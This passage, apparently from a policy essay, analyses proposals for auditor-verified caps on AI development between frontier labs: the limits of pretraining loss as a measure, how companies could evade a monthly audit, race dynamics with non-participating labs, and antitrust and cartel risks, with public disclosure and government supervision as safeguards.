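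Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most basic one is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of the figures, with capability scores from an index that Anthropic uses:

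| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable.

Kaplan also considers the measure easy to game, because a developer can change the number by rearranging its training or the format of the test. For example, a company near the limit might end pretraining early and teach the model the rest in a later stage that the measure does not cover. Companies are also hard to compare because each measures loss on its own computer code. Outsiders can compare how quickly the numbers fall, but not the numbers themselves. An auditor could test every model on the same secret text, but the models divide text into pieces differently, which would still affect the scores.

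A limit on loss might even make development more dangerous by pushing companies toward reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies waiting at a limit could use the time to find better ways to train models. Progress might then jump when the limit was lifted.

The measure could still be useful despite these objections. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall. If that held for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, which would give safety researchers twice as long before AI reached any given level. But Ivanov doubts that the result would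 carry over directly, because companies under a cap would put more effort into everything the cap didn't cover.

The exchange also revealed competitive information. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". OpenAI's curve included an unreleased model, and Anthropic's included three, the latest of them well ahead of its best public model. Each company therefore learned that its closest rival had a stronger model it had not released, and such news can speed up a close race.

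Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI accelerates AI research. Several measures would be harder to game than one, but rivals would also learn more from them unless an embedded evaluator kept the details private.

### A monthly yes or no

Suppose companies A and B each agree to use no more than 100 units of compute a month on automated research. On the fifth of each month, an auditor with access to both companies' records tells each company whether the other stayed within the limit the month before.

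If the answer is yes, company A learns only that company B's recorded use was at or below 100 units. That may be enough for A to keep its own promise if it mainly feared that B was using far more compute.

The auditor could answer yes even if B classified some automated research as ordinary engineering, rented chips through another company, or moved the compute it saved into a larger pretraining run. B's research could also become more efficient. If each unit of compute achieved 10 percent more every month, 100 units would do the work of about 314 after a year, and the auditor would still truthfully answer yes.

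If B broke the limit on the first day of a month, A would not learn of it for about five weeks. If the auditor had a 30 percent chance of noticing a violation each month, B would have a 12 percent chance of hiding one for six months. The real chance could be much higher, because a trick that fools the auditor in January will probably fool it again in February.

Then there is company C, which has not joined. Suppose A and B are six months ahead of C, measured at normal speed, and the deal slows them while C continues as before:

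| Speed of A and B under the deal | Time until C catches up | Delay to the most advanced AI by then |
|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters of normal | 24 months | 6 months |
| Half of normal | 12 months | 6 months |
| A quarter of normal | 8 months | 6 months |

Even the strictest limit cannot delay the frontier by more than the six-month lead that A and B started with, because C then takes over. This assumes that C's progress does not depend on theirs. If C had been learning from A and B's released models, slowing them would slow C too, and the delay would be longer.

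C gains customers, staff and investors while its rivals, A and B, hold back, and it pays nothing toward the audit. If the auditor's answers are public, C can also confirm that A and B are still holding back. A and B therefore have good reason to want a law that binds C. They may want it out of concern for safety, but they would also want it if they were only trying to protect their lead.

### When a deal harms everyone else

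A and B might profit from the cap even if it did nothing for safety. They would spend less on research, and customers would wait longer for better models and perhaps pay more for existing ones. A company can seek agreement with its main rival while seeking advantage over everyone else. The argument that verification helps parties seeking agreement covers only the interests of the parties to the deal, so it leaves out the effects on everyone else.

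Forethought lists price-setting among the possible abuses of confidential coordination tools. It also observes that small groups with clear interests can often organize more easily than the public, which can lead to cartels. An auditor that can confirm two companies are obeying a research cap without revealing their secrets could just as easily confirm that neither had cut its prices. Cartels often fail because members secretly cheat, which better checking would prevent.

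Competition law exists partly to prevent collusion. The main US statute, the Sherman Act, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and European Union law has a similar rule. Courts and regulators may also object when rivals exchange sensitive information, since a company that knows its competitors' plans has less need to compete. Using an intermediary does not automatically make the exchange legal.

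Until 2023, US agencies had guidelines for exchanges of information between competitors that they would normally leave alone. An outside party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old. Each published statistic had to combine data from at least five companies, with none contributing more than a quarter. Two AI companies could not have met that standard. If A used 80 units and the auditor reported an average of 90, A could work out that B used 100. The auditor could avoid this problem by reporting only whether each company kept to the cap, but the law also applies to the cap, because it is an agreement between competitors to do less research.

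Safety concerns may not be enough to justify an agreement between competitors. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court rejected this defense and said that such arguments were for Congress. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. The carmakers' technical talks had also covered matters that the Commission considered legitimate, so the same meetings can include both useful cooperation and collusion.

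The carmakers' agreement left the public with dirtier air, whereas an AI cap is supposed to protect the public from a danger. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for AI developers, cites a survey in which 93 percent of 51 experts thought companies should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But a court or regulator would have to decide whether a particular cap reduced the danger or mainly saved the companies money.

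### Keeping a safety deal from becoming a cartel

Companies A and B could keep their records private but publish the cap, the exact question they put to the auditor, and the monthly answers. Outsiders could then object to a limit that had little to do with safety, and the companies could not quietly add a question about prices. The public may have trouble judging a technical limit, however, when even the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how much perplexity can show. Forethought sketches a further check, in which an AI system compares an institution's public claims with its internal records. Such a system could flag a memo that described a safety cap as a way to cut costs, unless the company had doctored its files.

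Government supervision could provide both independent auditors and legal permission to coordinate. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US government used the Defense Production Act to give medical suppliers antitrust protection while they coordinated under official supervision. For AI, the U.S. House bill would have the Commerce Department license verification organizations that can show they are independent of the industry. It would also require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and neither could hold a financial interest in the other. These audits would test a company against its own published safety framework, so they would not be enough for a joint cap.

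Supervision protects the public only if the supervisor will stand up to the companies. On September 29, 2026, technology executives signed a White House accord on what President Trump calls "super intelligence". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes the accord's internal controls, outside audits and board oversight as voluntary, though the government was considering giving them legal force. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized part of the terms as "police yourselves". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since cited the accord as a basis for discussing limits on perplexity.

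Altman also said that OpenAI helped shape the wording of *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This gives the companies influence over which rules the government considers, though it is not evidence of bad faith, since they know the technology best. *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026) reports that 26 state attorneys general urged Congress to pass AI safety rules without shielding the leading companies from competition.

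Open membership would let C join on the same terms as A and B, but the terms could still favor the leaders. A cap of 100 units of compute for every company would let a smaller one catch up. A cap of 20 percent of each company's compute would allow 200 units to a company with 1,000 and only 40 to a company with 200, which would keep the larger company ahead. Audits could also cost smaller companies a larger share of their budgets. A $20 million audit is 0.2 percent of a $10 billion budget but 2 percent of a $1 billion one. The House bill reduces this burden by limiting assessments by licensed verifiers to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

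Letting every company join protects small companies better than it protects customers, because a cartel is strongest when no competitor is left outside it. Customers' protection would depend more on public rules, an independent supervisor and how narrow the limit was. A cap on automated research would still leave companies free to compete on price, reliability and the models they already had. An agreement on release dates would remove much more of that competition, and more accurate checks would make the agreement more effective.
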